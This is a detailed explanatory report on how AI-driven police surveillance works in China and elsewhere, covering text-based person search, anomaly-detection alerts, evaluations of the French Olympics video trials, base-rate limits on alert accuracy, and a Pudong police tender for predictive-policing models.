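Picture A comes first because its arrow is about 16 degrees from the query's, while B's is about 53 degrees away. A's higher score, 0.96, means only that A fits the sentence better than B does, not that the software is 96 percent sure.

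The encoders learn these directions from pictures that already have captions. Sun, Zheng and Ding (2026), in *Harnessing Weak Pair Uncertainty for Text-based Person Search*, set out the usual procedure, called contrastive learning. The computer takes a batch of matched pairs, scores every caption against every picture, and works out how strongly each caption favors its own picture over the others:

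*S* = exp(cos(own picture) / τ) / sum of exp(cos(each picture) / τ)

The penalty is −ln *S*, and τ, the "temperature", sets how sharply the formula separates close scores. If τ is 0.1 and the caption in the example belongs to picture A, *S* is about 0.97 and the penalty is 0.03. If it belongs to B, *S* is about 0.03 and the penalty is 3.6, so the training program adjusts both encoders to bring the caption closer to B and push it away from A. The program also applies the formula from each picture to the captions. After many adjustments, the encoders can place sentences and pictures that were never in the training data.

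Hikvision describes AcuSeek in the same terms. Its page shows an image encoder and a text encoder, trained on "massive image-text pairs", that map images and text into a shared vector space. The page doesn't give the size of the model or the training data.

Text search itself doesn't need a chatbot that looks at video, though Olcott's attribution of it to "the integration of LLMs into devices" may suggest one. A text encoder of this kind doesn't generate text, and the two encoders together can be small by today's standards. IRRA, a widely used research system, has under 200 million adjustable numbers. In *Cross-Resolution Semantic Transfer for Robust Text-to-Image Retrieval in Low-Resolution Surveillance*, Qian, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured it processing 315 pictures a second.

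A language model could instead look at all the candidate pictures and rank them. *Can Frontier LLMs Match Natively Multimodal Embeddings?* (2026) tested this on sets of look-alike images of general scenes, not surveillance footage. The best embedding model put the right image first 80.4 percent of the time, compared with 79.6 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 78.9 percent for GPT-4.1. These differences are within the margin of error. Newer language models may well do better, but using one to rank every stored picture in a city would take far more computing than comparing embeddings.

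### From the keyboard to the clip

Say the woman in the red hat walked past a station camera at 14:10. A detector found her in the image and cropped out a picture of her, which the image encoder turned into an embedding. The system stored the embedding with the camera's number and the time.

When the officer types her sentence the next morning, the text encoder runs once. The system compares the result with the stored embeddings, ranks them by cosine similarity and shows the top matches. If she limits the search to six cameras and one afternoon, it compares fewer embeddings. *In PRAISE of Attributes* (2026) set up its tests the same way, encoding all the pictures once and reusing the results for every query.

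The numbers for a real city are surprisingly manageable. Whether Beihai's police plan to search by text isn't known, but if they made an embedding of 512 numbers, at two bytes per number, for each of the 24.5 million images a day they want to handle, they would need

24.5 million × 512 × 2 bytes ≈ 25 gigabytes a day,

or about 9 terabytes a year, which fits on a single large hard disk. The encoder would have to process 284 pictures a second on average, slightly fewer than IRRA managed. The pictures themselves, at 100 kilobytes each, would take up about 100 times as much space. A police force could therefore afford to keep the searchable index long after deleting the video, though it would then learn only that somebody fitting the description had passed a certain camera at a certain time.

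Hikvision (2025) says in its launch statement that AcuSeek responds "in seconds", and gives sample searches such as "white van", "person walking a dog" and "child carrying a backpack". The trade publication asmag reported the American branch's claim that investigations which used to need 45 minutes of manual review now take less than ten seconds. The speed is credible because the search requires little calculation. But ten seconds can't include the time an officer spends checking the results, which depends on the system's accuracy. Hikvision says the system "precisely" interprets complex descriptions, but its launch statement gives no error rate.

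### How often the right person comes first

Academic researchers do publish error rates. Their most common test is CUHK-PEDES, a collection of 40,206 pictures of 13,003 people. According to *STaG* (2026), the test set has 3,074 pictures of 1,000 people and 6,156 written descriptions, and descriptions across the whole collection average 23 words. For each description, the software ranks all 3,074 pictures by how well they match. The usual measure is top-1 accuracy, the share of descriptions for which the top-ranked picture shows the right person.

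Sun and colleagues reached 77.88 percent. The earlier methods in their comparison scored between 44.4 and 79.98 percent, and the highest-scoring one used extra information about body parts. The right person was among Sun and colleagues' first ten pictures 94.57 percent of the time, which is probably the more useful figure for an officer, who can quickly look through ten pictures. *CONQUER* (2026) and *ROGLE* (2026) report 77.13 and 76.93 percent on the same test, and scores about ten points lower on another collection, ICFG-PEDES.

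These systems were all trained on pictures of pedestrians. *In PRAISE of Attributes* reports that CLIP, a general vision-language model without that training, scored only 8.9 percent on CUHK-PEDES. So a vendor can't simply put a general model in a camera, and accuracy depends a good deal on how closely the training pictures resemble what the camera films.

Scores drop when the test looks more like police work. *SA-Person* (2025) lists which collections contain pictures cropped to one person, as CUHK-PEDES does, and which contain whole scenes where the software has to find the people first. In *ICON*, Wang, Lv and colleagues (2026) tested their system on two collections of whole scenes. It ranked the right person first for 58.48 percent of descriptions in one and 36.74 percent in the other, which came from campus cameras. For the campus cameras, the first ten results included the right person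 only 62 percent of the time.

| Test | What the software searches | Right person first | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUHK-PEDES | Cropped pictures | 77.9% | Sun and colleagues |
| ICFG-PEDES | Cropped pictures | 67.7% | *CONQUER* |
| RSTPReid | Cropped pictures from several cameras | 65.2% | *ROGLE* |
| CUHK-SYSU-TBPS | Whole scenes | 58.5% | Wang and colleagues |
| CUHK-PEDES, very low resolution | Cropped pictures, blurred | 54.8% | Qian and colleagues |
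| PRW-TBPS | Whole scenes from campus cameras | 36.7% | Wang and colleagues |

Street searches differ from all of these tests in ways that mostly make them harder. Beihai's planned 24.5 million images a day are about 8,000 times as many as in the CUHK-PEDES test, and Wang and colleagues found that accuracy fell steadily as they enlarged the collection from 50 scenes to 4,000. People wrote the test descriptions while looking at the pictures, but a witness works from memory. Police searches can also be shorter. "A woman wearing a red hat" has six words, while the average test description has 23. The test collection also always includes the right picture. In a street search, the thief may have avoided every camera, but the software will still rank the images it has and put someone else first.

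In one respect, the test is stricter than an officer might be. It counts a result as wrong if it shows a different woman in an identical red hat, even though she matches the description. An officer who wants to see every woman in a red hat would count that result as correct.

Park and colleagues tested that kind of search, which aims to find everyone who fits a description. They used 267,885 pictures and 65 attributes, training their system on 26 of the attributes and searching for all 65. The system was the best overall in the study, and on average 55 percent of the first five pictures it returned matched the query. An officer using it could therefore expect more than two in five top results to be wrong. These percentages are rough because the study ran only one query for each attribute.

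### Searches that go wrong

Searches can also fail on negation. If the shopkeeper says that the woman wore no hat and the officer types that, the results may show women wearing hats. Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025) found in *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* that models of this type often give "a dog" and "no dog" almost the same embedding. In one of their tests, CLIP picked the right description of an image 82 percent of the time when that description stated what was present, and 3 percent when it stated what was absent. Larger models of the same family did no better.

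The training explains most of this. According to *Not Just What's There* (2026), at most 0.7 percent of training captions contain a negation, since people seldom mention what isn't in a photograph when they caption it. A model can do very well in training by matching "dog" to dogs and ignoring words like "no". In *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models*, Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues (2026) searched 25,000 images with simple queries, such as a supermarket with a shopping cart but no cashier. The first result was right 44.9 percent of the time. They then found a direction in the text encoder that corresponds to negation and shifted the queries along it, which raised the figure to 54.3 percent.

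That is progress, but a tag filter set to "hat: no" would avoid the problem altogether. A product could also send the first hundred results to a larger model and ask whether the woman in each one is wearing a hat. Sammani and colleagues say such models answer this kind of question well. Hikvision lists people "not wearing helmets when required" among the things AcuSeek can find, so it may have done something similar, or trained the model on images of bareheaded people at building sites.

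Because the model tends to ignore grammar, it can also mix up the colors of different clothes. "A red hat and a black coat" contains the same words as "a black hat and a red coat", and a single embedding may not record which color belongs to which garment. Wang and colleagues add that models give too much weight to whatever stands out, such as red clothing, and too little to the rest. They also describe software mistaking black trousers for a black backpack. A search for a woman in a red hat will therefore probably return some women in red coats.

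*Rare attributes* are difficult because the model has seen few examples of them, and they are hardest for systems that specialize in ordinary pedestrians. In Park and colleagues' tests, 73 percent of IRRA's first five results were right for attributes it had trained on, compared with 31 percent for unfamiliar kinds, such as wheelchairs, canes and fighting. Park and colleagues designed their own system to keep more of CLIP's general knowledge, and it reached 66 percent on the unfamiliar kinds. It reached only 41 percent on a group of untrained attributes that included hats and caps, so even the newspaper's example is not an especially easy search.

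*Poor pictures* lack the details that a description depends on. When Qian and colleagues shrank the CUHK-PEDES pictures to 32 by 16 pixels, IRRA's top-1 accuracy fell from 73.38 to 54.75 percent. At that size, a standing person's head is about four pixels high. When the researchers also added blur, compression, darkness and noise, their baseline system got about 50 percent. Many cameras switch to infrared at night and film in black and white, so no software can tell from the footage that a hat is red.

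Darkness can also make the detector miss people entirely. *AegisBench* (2026) describes a detector trained for search and rescue that found 2 of the 759 people in 300 very dark drone images. People look tiny from a drone, and a street camera under a lamp should do far better. But if the detector misses someone, the system never creates an embedding for that person, so no typed description can find them later.

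*Similar people* are the most ordinary problem and probably the hardest to solve. Most of the mistakes illustrated in *Improving Text-based Person Search via Part-level Cross-modal Correspondence* (2025) are near misses, such as a person with the right clothes but no bag. Even with perfect software, if one in 10,000 of Beihai's daily images showed a woman in a red hat, a search of one day would return 2,450 pictures, and the officer would have to narrow them down by place and time.

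More detailed descriptions also improve search accuracy. In *What Should We Ask Next?* (2026), the software generates follow-up questions about the person's appearance, and five rounds of questions raised IRRA's top-1 accuracy on CUHK-PEDES by 7.21 points.

### What changes for the police

An officer with no suspect can now start from a description alone. According to Hikvision, an operator can find a white car with AcuSeek and then pass the result to AcuSearch, which looks for the same car on other cameras and produces a timeline of its appearances. Hikvision's example is a vehicle, but Chinese police have asked for the same kind of tracing for people. If a picture shows the person's face clearly, the police can compare it with their records. An officer could thus get from "a red hat" to a person's route and name.

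This is useful for investigating a theft, and a wrong result does little harm if the officer looks at the picture and rejects the match. But if the officer doesn't look carefully, a woman with the same hat who was near the shop may have to explain herself, and she may not know that a similarity score is the reason.

The police can also search for a group by appearance, without naming anyone. They can ask for everyone carrying a placard near a government office last Tuesday, or every woman in a headscarf at a bus station. Watch lists required officials to choose people first, and a fixed list of tags limited what they could search for. The new method works the same way for a headscarf as for a hat, though Hikvision's examples are mostly vans, suitcases and dog walkers, and Olcott doesn't report a search for protesters or a religious minority. Errors may not protect the people in such a group,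 because an official who wants 200 faces from a demonstration can accept a list on which 80 are wrong.

The software retrieves pictures that cameras have already taken and ranks them by how well they match a typed description. It does not predict what anyone will do next. If an officer typed "a man about to attack someone", she would get pictures resembling those that people caption that way, perhaps of men shouting or running, but she couldn't learn from them what any of the men intended. Hikvision and Dahua also offer alarms that users define in words. The software compares the stored description with live pictures, so it can detect a man with a knife as soon as the knife is visible.

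## How does a camera system decide that behaviour is abnormal?

An officer searching old footage can look through the ranked images and stop whenever she likes. For an alarm, someone must decide in advance how unusual a scene has to be before the system alerts the control room. Most problems with abnormal-behavior alerts come from where this cut-off is set and how rare dangerous events are.

This software, generally called anomaly detection, flags behavior that departs from a rule or from what is usual at a place. Olcott lists four examples (crowd build-ups, erratic driving, unauthorized entry and lingering by bridges) but doesn't explain how Hikvision's or Huawei's products detect them. Hikvision's user manuals provide much of the missing detail. So does an official French evaluation, the Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées*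 (2025), which assesses France's trials of several of the same alerts around the 2024 Olympics. The trials took place under a law of May 2023 that let operators such as the Paris police, the railway company SNCF, the Paris transit operator RATP and the city of Cannes analyze live video at large events.

### The four alerts

A crowd alert depends on the number of people in an area divided by its size. Hikvision's *People Gathering Detection* describes a tool that lets a user mark up to four areas on the picture, set a density percentage and choose the hours when the rule applies. Software can detect and count each person in a thin crowd, but heads and bodies overlap in a dense one, so it usually estimates how many people are in each small patch of the picture and adds up the estimates. Calculating people per square meter also requires the ground area covered by each part of the picture, since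 a person near the camera fills far more of the image than one at the back. If the software counts 210 people in a marked area of 40 square meters, the density is 5.25 people per square meter, which sets off the alarm if the threshold is 5.

The French operators often set a high threshold, for example more than 10 people at over 5 per square meter. It was high enough that the Cannes film festival produced no crowd alerts. The same kind of tool, set to five people outside a government gate, would raise an alarm for a small group of petitioners. The software miscounted mainly when people stood so close together that they hid each other, or when the camera was too near to capture whole bodies.

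Erratic driving is harder to detect because the software has to reconstruct the car's path. It finds the car in each frame, links the detections into a track and converts the track into positions on the road. A simple rule could then flag any car that strays more than 0.8 meters from the middle of its lane, on alternate sides, three times in five seconds. That rule would flag a sober driver steering around potholes as well as a drunk one.

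Driving the wrong way is easier to define. In Hikvision's *Line Crossing Detection*, the user draws a line and chooses which direction of crossing triggers the alarm. The Paris police got 21 wrong-direction alerts during the Paralympics, and none was false. When these alerts fail, the cause is often a tracking error. In Cannes, the software lost track of a car's direction if the video skipped while the car was creeping forward or turning round. At the city's marathon, the direction setting was reversed, and the supplier didn't manage to fix it before the race ended.

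Camera systems detect unauthorized entry by checking whether something is inside a set zone. In Hikvision's *Intrusion Detection*, the user draws the zone and sets how long something must stay in it. The user can also set limits on the object's size and filter for people or vehicles. Perspective causes many of the errors. A passenger standing safely on a platform can appear to be on the track, because in a flat picture his head and chest overlap the rails. At an Olympic site in Vaires-sur-Marne, branches in the wind, animals and insects set off alarms. Many of the correct alerts were also of little use, because they concerned maintenance workers who were allowed to be there.

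Camera systems detect lingering by a bridge mainly with a timer. Hikvision's *Loitering Detection* lists a time limit of 1 to 10 seconds for the device it covers, while *Loitering*, from the camera maker Milesight, lists a range of 3 seconds to half an hour. On Seoul's bridges over the Han River, the limit is 300 seconds. The settings vary so much because no length of time separates a suicidal person from someone enjoying the view. Everybody who stops to take a photograph triggers an alert if the limit is ten seconds, but help may come too late if it is half an hour.

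A plausible system therefore also checks posture. A second model marks the position of a person's shoulders, hips and knees, and a rule flags anyone leaning far over the railing or climbing it. Climbing is strong evidence, but by then there is very little time to act. Posture detection is also unreliable. When the French operators tried to detect people who had fallen, the software couldn't distinguish them from people who had sat or lain down on purpose, and in Cannes it once mistook the pavement for a person.

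Mishara, Bardon and Dupont (2016), in *Can CCTV identify people in public transit stations who are at risk*, studied whether suicidal people in the Montreal metro behave differently enough to be identified on camera. Observers watched recordings of 60 people who attempted suicide there. Eighty percent had walked or stood on the yellow safety line, and 68 percent had kept looking down the tunnel. The researchers then mixed 63 five-minute clips from before an attempt with 56 clips from the same cameras at the same times on days without one, and asked 33 students to note what they saw. Two behaviors, leaving an object on the platform and pacing to and from the yellow line, identified 24 percent of the attempters with no false positives. The other behaviors also occurred among ordinary passengers.

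No false alarms in 56 clips is encouraging, but a method with a false alarm rate of about 5 percent could still produce that result by luck. At that rate, a metro system would wrongly flag a great many passengers every day. About half of the attempters acted within ten minutes of entering the station, so a timer has to be short to be useful, but a short timer also flags more people who are just waiting for a train.

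### Rules, habits and descriptions

Everything described so far, apart from the counting and the pose model, could have come from instructions an engineer wrote by hand. Hikvision's manuals cover entry, crowding and lingering as ordinary menu settings, with no language model involved. Two later generations of methods try to detect behaviour that the engineer didn't anticipate.

| | Hand-written rules | Models of what is usual | Vision-language models |
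|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Positions of people and vehicles, plus zones that a user draws | Ordinary footage of the place, then live frames | A few frames from a clip, plus written descriptions |
| Output | Alarm or no alarm | A score for how far each frame departs from the usual | A score or a yes/no answer, often with a reason in words |
| Threshold | A time, density, speed or line | A score that ordinary footage rarely exceeds | A cut-off on the score for "abnormal" |
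| Typical failure | Flags permitted behavior and misses anything without a rule | Flags whatever is rare, and breaks when the scene changes | Calls real incidents normal, or takes a harmless look-alike for a hazard |

The second generation learns from footage in which nothing happens. Some models learn to redraw such footage or to predict the next frame, and the worse they do on a new frame, the higher its anomaly score. Others keep a store of embeddings of normal frames and measure how far a new frame is from the nearest ones. Rashidi (2026), in *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability*, uses a plain version of this:

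anomaly score = 1 − average cosine similarity to the five nearest normal frames

If the five frames nearest to a picture of people walking have an average similarity of 0.97, the score is 0.03. If a cart appears on the path and the average drops to 0.88, the score is 0.12. An operator who sets the threshold at 0.10 gets an alert for the cart.

The cart is a real example of an "anomaly" in the research collections, along with bicycles on a walkway and people running. None of these is dangerous. As Rashidi puts it, these detectors flag unusual scenes, which may be harmless. Harmful behaviour can also look normal, as when a pickpocket works in a busy street.

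A variant of this generation also learns from footage of crimes. People label each video as containing an incident or not, without marking when it happens. Training then raises the score of the highest-scoring segment in each abnormal video above that of the highest-scoring segment in a normal one, until the model can pick out the incident. This works better in tests, but it needs footage of the kind of incident it is meant to detect, and very little footage exists of attacks like the one in Zhuhai.

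Vision-language models, the third generation, come with general knowledge of what fights and car crashes look like, but they need more than this to judge a scene because many harmless scenes resemble dangerous ones. *Beyond Hazard Resemblance* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by making the model weigh each possible hazard against an innocent explanation.

1. It cuts the video into two-second intervals and takes one frame per second.
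2. An encoder compares the frames with written descriptions of eight kinds of hazard, with harmless look-alikes for each one, and with ordinary activity.
3. For each hazard, the system subtracts the better-matching innocent explanation from the match with the hazard. A positive result means that the hazard fits better, for now.
4. A larger model gets these results together with frames from just before, during and just after the interval, and has to answer "abnormal" or "normal".

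For vehicles, the signs of a hazard include an impact, loss of control, a dangerous path or wreckage, while controlled braking or parking counts as a harmless resolution. The final score comes from the raw values *a* and *n* that the larger model assigns to the words "abnormal" and "normal":

score = exp(*a*) / (exp(*a*) + exp(*n*))

With *a* = 2 and *n* = 1, the score is 0.73. Nobody has checked whether 73 percent of clips with that score show an incident, so the score may not be a true probability, and an operator still has to choose a threshold by trial and error.

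The system also uses footage from the two seconds after the moment it is judging, which is easy with a recording but delays a live alert by two seconds. That delay might matter when somebody is on a railing, though it hardly matters for a crowd.

A model that has to answer yes or no, without being told which anomalies to look for, tends to answer "normal". *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Surveillance?* (Yao, Danesh Pazho and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small Google model, could detect anomalous behavior in short campus surveillance clips. With general instructions, the model was nearly always right when it flagged a clip, but it usually caught under 10 percent of the abnormal ones. When the instructions also named the anomalies, such as fighting, the best version caught 53 percent, and 81 percent of the clips it flagged were abnormal. It did worse on a second,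 harder collection of clips.

The remedy brings back hand-written rules, since a list of anomalies to look for is a set of rules in plainer language. Asking the model to reason step by step can worsen the bias towards "normal", according to *Chain-of-Anomaly Thoughts with Large Vision-Language Models* (2025), which got better results by biasing the final decision towards "abnormal". Larger models may well do better than the one Yao and colleagues tested. But a model that runs in a camera or a roadside server must be small, and *Leveraging Multimodal LLM Descriptions of Activity for Explainable Semi-Supervised Video Anomaly Detection* (2025) describes its own method as too computationally demanding for real-time or large-scale use. The likely compromise is to screen all the footage with simple rules and send only the suspicious clips to a bigger model.

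### Test scores

Most researchers test their methods on UCF-Crime, a collection of 128 hours of real surveillance footage with 13 types of incident, including robberies, fights and road accidents. *Enhancing Weakly Supervised Multimodal Video Anomaly Detection through Text Guidance* (2026) lists 1,610 videos for training and 290 for testing.

The standard measure is AUC, the area under the ROC curve. The curve shows, for every possible threshold, what share of abnormal frames a system catches and what share of normal frames it wrongly flags. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen abnormal frame scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 50 percent and a perfect system 100 percent.

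| How the method learns | Example | AUC on UCF-Crime | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| From normal video only | GODS | 70.5% | *CoReVAD* |
| From videos labelled normal or abnormal | The 2018 baseline | 77.9% | *CoReVAD* |
| The same, with vision-language features | VadCLIP | 88.0% | *CoReVAD* |
| By adapting a vision-language model to the task | Holmes-VAU | 89.0% | *CoReVAD* |
| No training for the task | Ready-made models in combination | 86.3% | Park, Kim and Kim |

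The first four figures come from a comparison in *CoReVAD* (2026). The last comes from *Anomaly-Guided Observation and Two-Level Semantic Feedback for Training-Free Video Anomaly Analysis* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2026). It is impressive because a police force could in principle use such a system without collecting any videos of crimes. Comparing frames with captions alone scores 53.2 percent, barely better than guessing.

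Small differences between these scores mean little. The VERA method scores 86.6 percent in the *CoReVAD* comparison but 64.6 percent in *Context-structured Video Anomaly Detection with Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), which samples fewer frames from the same collection. Scores also depend on the kind of video. Park, Kim and Kim's system scores 91.7 percent on XD-Violence, which includes scenes from films, and 68.7 percent on UBnormal, which consists of computer-generated scenes.

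AUC also overstates how well a system finds rare events. It covers every threshold, including many that would be unworkable in a control room, while a working alarm uses only one. *Average precision* is a stricter measure of how many alerts are right as the threshold falls and the system catches more incidents. *Cog-VADU* (2026) recommends it for UCF-Crime because incidents take up only a small part of the footage. On XD-Violence, the system with an AUC of 91.7 percent has an average precision of 72.6 percent.

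Even that figure would drop on a real street, where incidents are much rarer. *LATERN* (2026) notes that 140 of the 290 videos in the UCF-Crime test set contain an incident, whereas a street camera may film for months without recording one. The labels in these collections also mark incidents while they are happening, so a score of 89 percent shows that software can recognize a robbery in progress, but not whether it could have picked out the robber five minutes earlier.

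### A new camera

A police force with thousands of cameras needs software that works in unfamiliar places. Rashidi tested this with four collections of campus and walkway footage and four ready-made image encoders. When the normal footage came from the same collection as the test footage, the average AUC was 70.4 percent. When it came from a different collection, the average was 49.9 percent, no better than chance. The encoder with the best same-collection result, 90.1 percent on one walkway, had the worst average across different collections. It had apparently learned that one scene in such detail that everything in other scenes registered as abnormal.

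Rashidi also reports about 31,900 false alarms an hour with a threshold low enough to catch 90 percent of the abnormal frames. This figure counts each wrongly flagged frame as an alarm. At ten frames a second, an hour has 36,000 frames, so the detector was flagging nearly nine in ten normal frames. Flagging 90 percent of frames at random would do about as badly. A real product would merge neighboring flagged frames into one alarm, so it would raise fewer alarms.

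The detector was deliberately simple, and a better one may work better in new places. More importantly, police can train the software on a few days of ordinary footage from each new camera instead of relying on footage from another city. Rashidi suggests something similar. The French operators adjusted their software to each site and considered this stage crucial. But they did it in fine weather, and when heavy rain fell at the start of the Olympics, they had to switch some cameras off. Extra furniture and puddles at the Gare du Nord also caused false alarms. If someone knocks a camera out of position, its zones no longer match the ground, and operators have to adjust the software again. That is manageable for a few hundred cameras, but a Chinese city with tens of thousands would need staff to keep making these adjustments, and local governments that are short of money may not pay for them.

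### Alerts in stations and streets

Once the French systems were running, the simpler alerts were mostly right.

| Alert | Operator | Right | Wrong | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry into a forbidden zone | RATP | 1,222 | 324 | 79% |
| Entry into a forbidden zone | SNCF | 660 | 233 | 74% |
| Crowd density | RATP | 305 | 41 | 88% |
| Crowd density | Paris police | 359 | 42 | 90% |
| Abandoned object | RATP | 42 | 151 | 22% |

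The figures for forbidden zones and crowds are the best reason to think that two of Olcott's four alerts, unauthorized entry and crowd build-ups, can work. But the RATP also counted how many alerts were operationally relevant, and found only 11 of the 1,546 for forbidden zones (0.7 percent) and one of the 346 for crowds. A vendor could therefore truthfully advertise 79 percent precision for a system whose alerts are almost never operationally relevant.

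As a partial excuse, the Comité d'évaluation says that so many officers were present during the Olympics that they would have noticed most incidents anyway, and that the software might be more useful on an ordinary night. The command room acted on 55 of the Paris police's alerts during the Paralympics. Across the whole trial, though, the committee found that very few interventions depended on the software, including only one for the Paris police.

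At the Cannes film festival, a badly chosen threshold led the system to raise 37,194 alarms. Operators dealt with 25,639 of them, and none required an officer on the spot. The city later raised the thresholds and chose its cameras more carefully, and by the time of the Christmas market staff found the alerts easier to handle. The only check on the ground in the entire Cannes trial took place at that market, after the software reported a weapon that turned out to be a blunt sword won at a fairground stall.

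The trial gives much weaker evidence about missed events, because finding them requires people to watch all the footage the software analyses, which the operators rarely did. After dangerous crowding at the Gare de Lyon on 30 July 2024 triggered no alert, SNCF found that none of the cameras set up for crowds had a suitable view. A French Senate committee concluded in 2025 that the results were too limited to justify either keeping the system or dropping it.

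### Ten people in a million

Suppose that a million people walk past a city's cameras in a day and that 10 of them are in danger, perhaps because they are about to attempt suicide. Suppose also that the system is better than any in the tests above, catching 95 percent of the people in danger and wrongly flagging only 0.1 percent of the others.

- People in danger whom it flags: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5
- Other people whom it flags: 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000
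- Precision: 9.5 / 1,009.5 ≈ 0.9%

So the control room gets about 1,010 alerts, and more than 99 percent of them are wrong. The reason is the base rate, which is how common the event is among all the cases that the system examines. There are so few people in danger that even a tiny error rate among everybody else swamps them. The general formula, with *b* for the base rate, *s* for the share of real cases the system catches and *f* for the share of other people it wrongly flags, is

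precision = *s* × *b* / (*s* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*)).

Catching all 10 people instead of 9.5 would raise the share of correct alerts only to 1 percent. Raising the threshold helps more, but the system then misses more people. If the stricter setting wrongly flags 0.01 percent of people and catches 60 percent of those in danger, it produces about 106 alerts a day, of which 6 are right, and misses 4 people a day instead of one every other day. For half of the alerts to be right at the original catch rate, the system could wrongly flag only about one person in 105,000.

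Changing where the cameras point is often easier. On a bridge at night, perhaps one in a thousand passers-by is in danger. Almost half of the alerts from the same system, with the same error rates, would be correct there. This favors Olcott's bridge example over a system that searches a whole city for suicidal people.

Even the poor version can be worth having if checking an alert takes little time. An operator who spends 20 seconds on each of the 1,010 clips needs under six hours, less than one shift, and may save nine lives. If an officer had to walk to each location and every visit took ten minutes, the city would need about 21 shifts a day, though it might still decide that this was worth the money. Acting on an alert makes sense if the benefit of one right alert is greater than the harm of all the wrong ones that come with it. Here there are about 105 wrong alerts for each right one,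 and a saved life easily outweighs 105 short conversations with people who were only looking at the river.

Seoul runs a system of this kind, with cameras that alert rescuers when someone lingers in certain places on a bridge or enters an unsafe area. The Star's *AI cameras help to spot suicide attempts* (2026) reports that nearly 900 cameras on 17 bridges identified over 1,200 incidents in a year, and that rescuers, who can reach most bridges within five minutes, failed to save about eight people. Every dispatch can get a proper response because there are few of them. The Korea Times' *At Seoul's bridge control center, AI helps stop 99% of suicide attempts* reports that the control center sends out crews for three to four suspected attempts a day.

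The head of the center credits the system with raising the rescue rate from 56 percent in 2012 to over 99 percent, but most of that improvement came before the system was introduced. Screenshot Media's *South Korea is testing AI cameras to predict suicide attempts at bridges* put the rate at 96 percent when people were still watching the screens unaided. When the pilot was about to start, a rescue chief quoted by Euronews (2021) expected only to find cases "a bit faster". The rate could also rise because the cameras pick up more people who would never have jumped, so the number of deaths is a better guide. With nearly 500 attempts a year at that time, a 96 percent rescue rate would mean about 20 deaths a year, compared with about eight now. If the two counts cover roughly the same bridges, this is still a good result for a simple system of cameras and a timer.

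False alerts do more harm when they lead to something worse than a conversation. If police detained everyone the system in the example flagged, they would lock up about 1,000 harmless people a day to reach nine or ten who were dangerous. An identity check or a note in a police file does less harm than detention, but a note can stay there for years. Police who expect most alerts to be right also have little reason to look closely before they act, and without that quick check the alerts are no longer worthwhile.

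The wrong alerts fall repeatedly on some of the same people, because a timer keeps flagging anyone who regularly stays in one place, such as street vendors, anglers and people with nowhere else to go. In the French trial, the software for detecting abandoned luggage sometimes reported people who were sitting still, and the committee noted that these people were often homeless.

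## What happens in a police command room, and which parts use language models?

In June 2026, the police in Pudong, a Shanghai district of more than five million people, invited bids for a "digital policing early-warning and control system". They offered up to Rmb16.506 million and wanted delivery within seven months of signing the contract. They want the system to move their work from passive response to active prevention, and they hope it will become a model for the rest of the country.

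The tender lists 127 modules, and cameras play only a small part in them. Their main data source is the record of calls to 110, the police emergency number. The tender explicitly calls for a large language model in only one tool, which writes reports.

In an invented example, a woman calls 110 because her upstairs neighbor, after a quarrel about a leak, has threatened to pour petrol on her door.

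### From a phone call to a record

At set intervals, the system copies new incidents from the district's database. It removes duplicates, since several residents may report the same quarrel, and puts all the times into one format. It then works out where each incident happened. In the tender's example, the software splits "No. 1800 Kangqiao Road, Pudong New Area, Shanghai" into four parts, matches them to a library of standard addresses and adds map coordinates. If a caller describes a place only vaguely, the software compares the wording with that of earlier incidents.

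Mistakes at this stage affect later stages. If the woman's previous call is on file under the name of her housing compound and this one under a street number, the system counts two places with one call each, and a warning that requires two calls from the same place will not go off. If the software instead assigns every vague address to the compound's front gate, the gate will look like a trouble spot. The police seem to know this, because they want a separate module for correcting addresses by hand.

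Software then picks out the people, places and objects in the text of the call. In this case it should find a dispute, a threat and petrol. The tender calls the technique "NLP", for natural language processing, which can mean an LLM or a much older and simpler method, such as a list of keywords. A keyword search for "petrol" would also flag a call from a driver who had run out of it.

Language models are better at this kind of distinction, and companies are selling them to the police for that purpose. Vivian Wang (2025), in *China’s Security State Sells an A.I. Dream*, reported from a Beijing conference where technology companies addressed police officers. Fang Ce of iFlytek, a speech-recognition company, said its software could help officers log and analyze emergency calls, and could infer that someone was talking about a crime even without the usual keywords. Wang found it hard to tell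 how many of the products worked and how many the companies were exaggerating to win contracts.

### Linking people, places and objects

The Pudong police want to store much of this information in a knowledge graph, a database that records things as points and the relationships between them as lines. The points include addresses, homes, buildings, housing compounds, companies, neighborhood volunteers and people with police records. Other graphs cover objects, cases and police officers.

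If the neighbor has a record, he is one of these points. Lines connect him to his flat, the flat to the building, and perhaps him to an old case in which someone set fire to a scooter. An officer can follow the lines to find out whether anyone in the building has a history with fire. If the records were in separate databases, the officer would have to look up the building, copy out the residents' names and search for each one.

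Some of the lines are facts, such as who lives where, and others are guesses. The tender calls for a model that learns from past cases which offenders are connected, and which objects and events belong to which person. Two men who appear in the same case file may be accomplices or may have fought each other, but both relationships can appear on the screen as a line between two names. The tender doesn't limit how many of the lines may be wrong.

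Ready-made searches let officers do more with these connections. With one, they can submit a photograph, choose how close a match must be, and have software download all the matching pictures with names and locations. Another checks whether members of a group have visited sensitive places or gathered together. Neither search predicts anything, but the second would be very useful for finding out what a group of petitioners has been doing.

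Other local governments have systems built mainly for this kind of tracking. Wang reports that SDIC Intelligence, a state-owned company at the Beijing conference, had won a contract worth about $2 million from a county government in southwestern China. Its platform analyzes people's "frequented areas, activity patterns and locations". Pudong budgeted a similar amount, about $2.4 million, for a system that covers far more kinds of police work.

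### The 17 models

The tender lists 17 "AI models", most of which recommend patrols or issue warnings.

| Purpose | Models in the tender |
|---|---|
| Patrols | Recommended stops; recommended routes; analysis of routes; overall evaluation |
| Risky places | Places with many incidents; closely watched venues with many incidents; places with many incidents of selected types |
| Risky events | Missing people with mental disorders; disputes; threats; incidents involving schools; incidents involving medical care |
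| Risky objects | Knives; explosives; petrol |
| Other | Unusual activity at street-front shops; matching of community police tasks |

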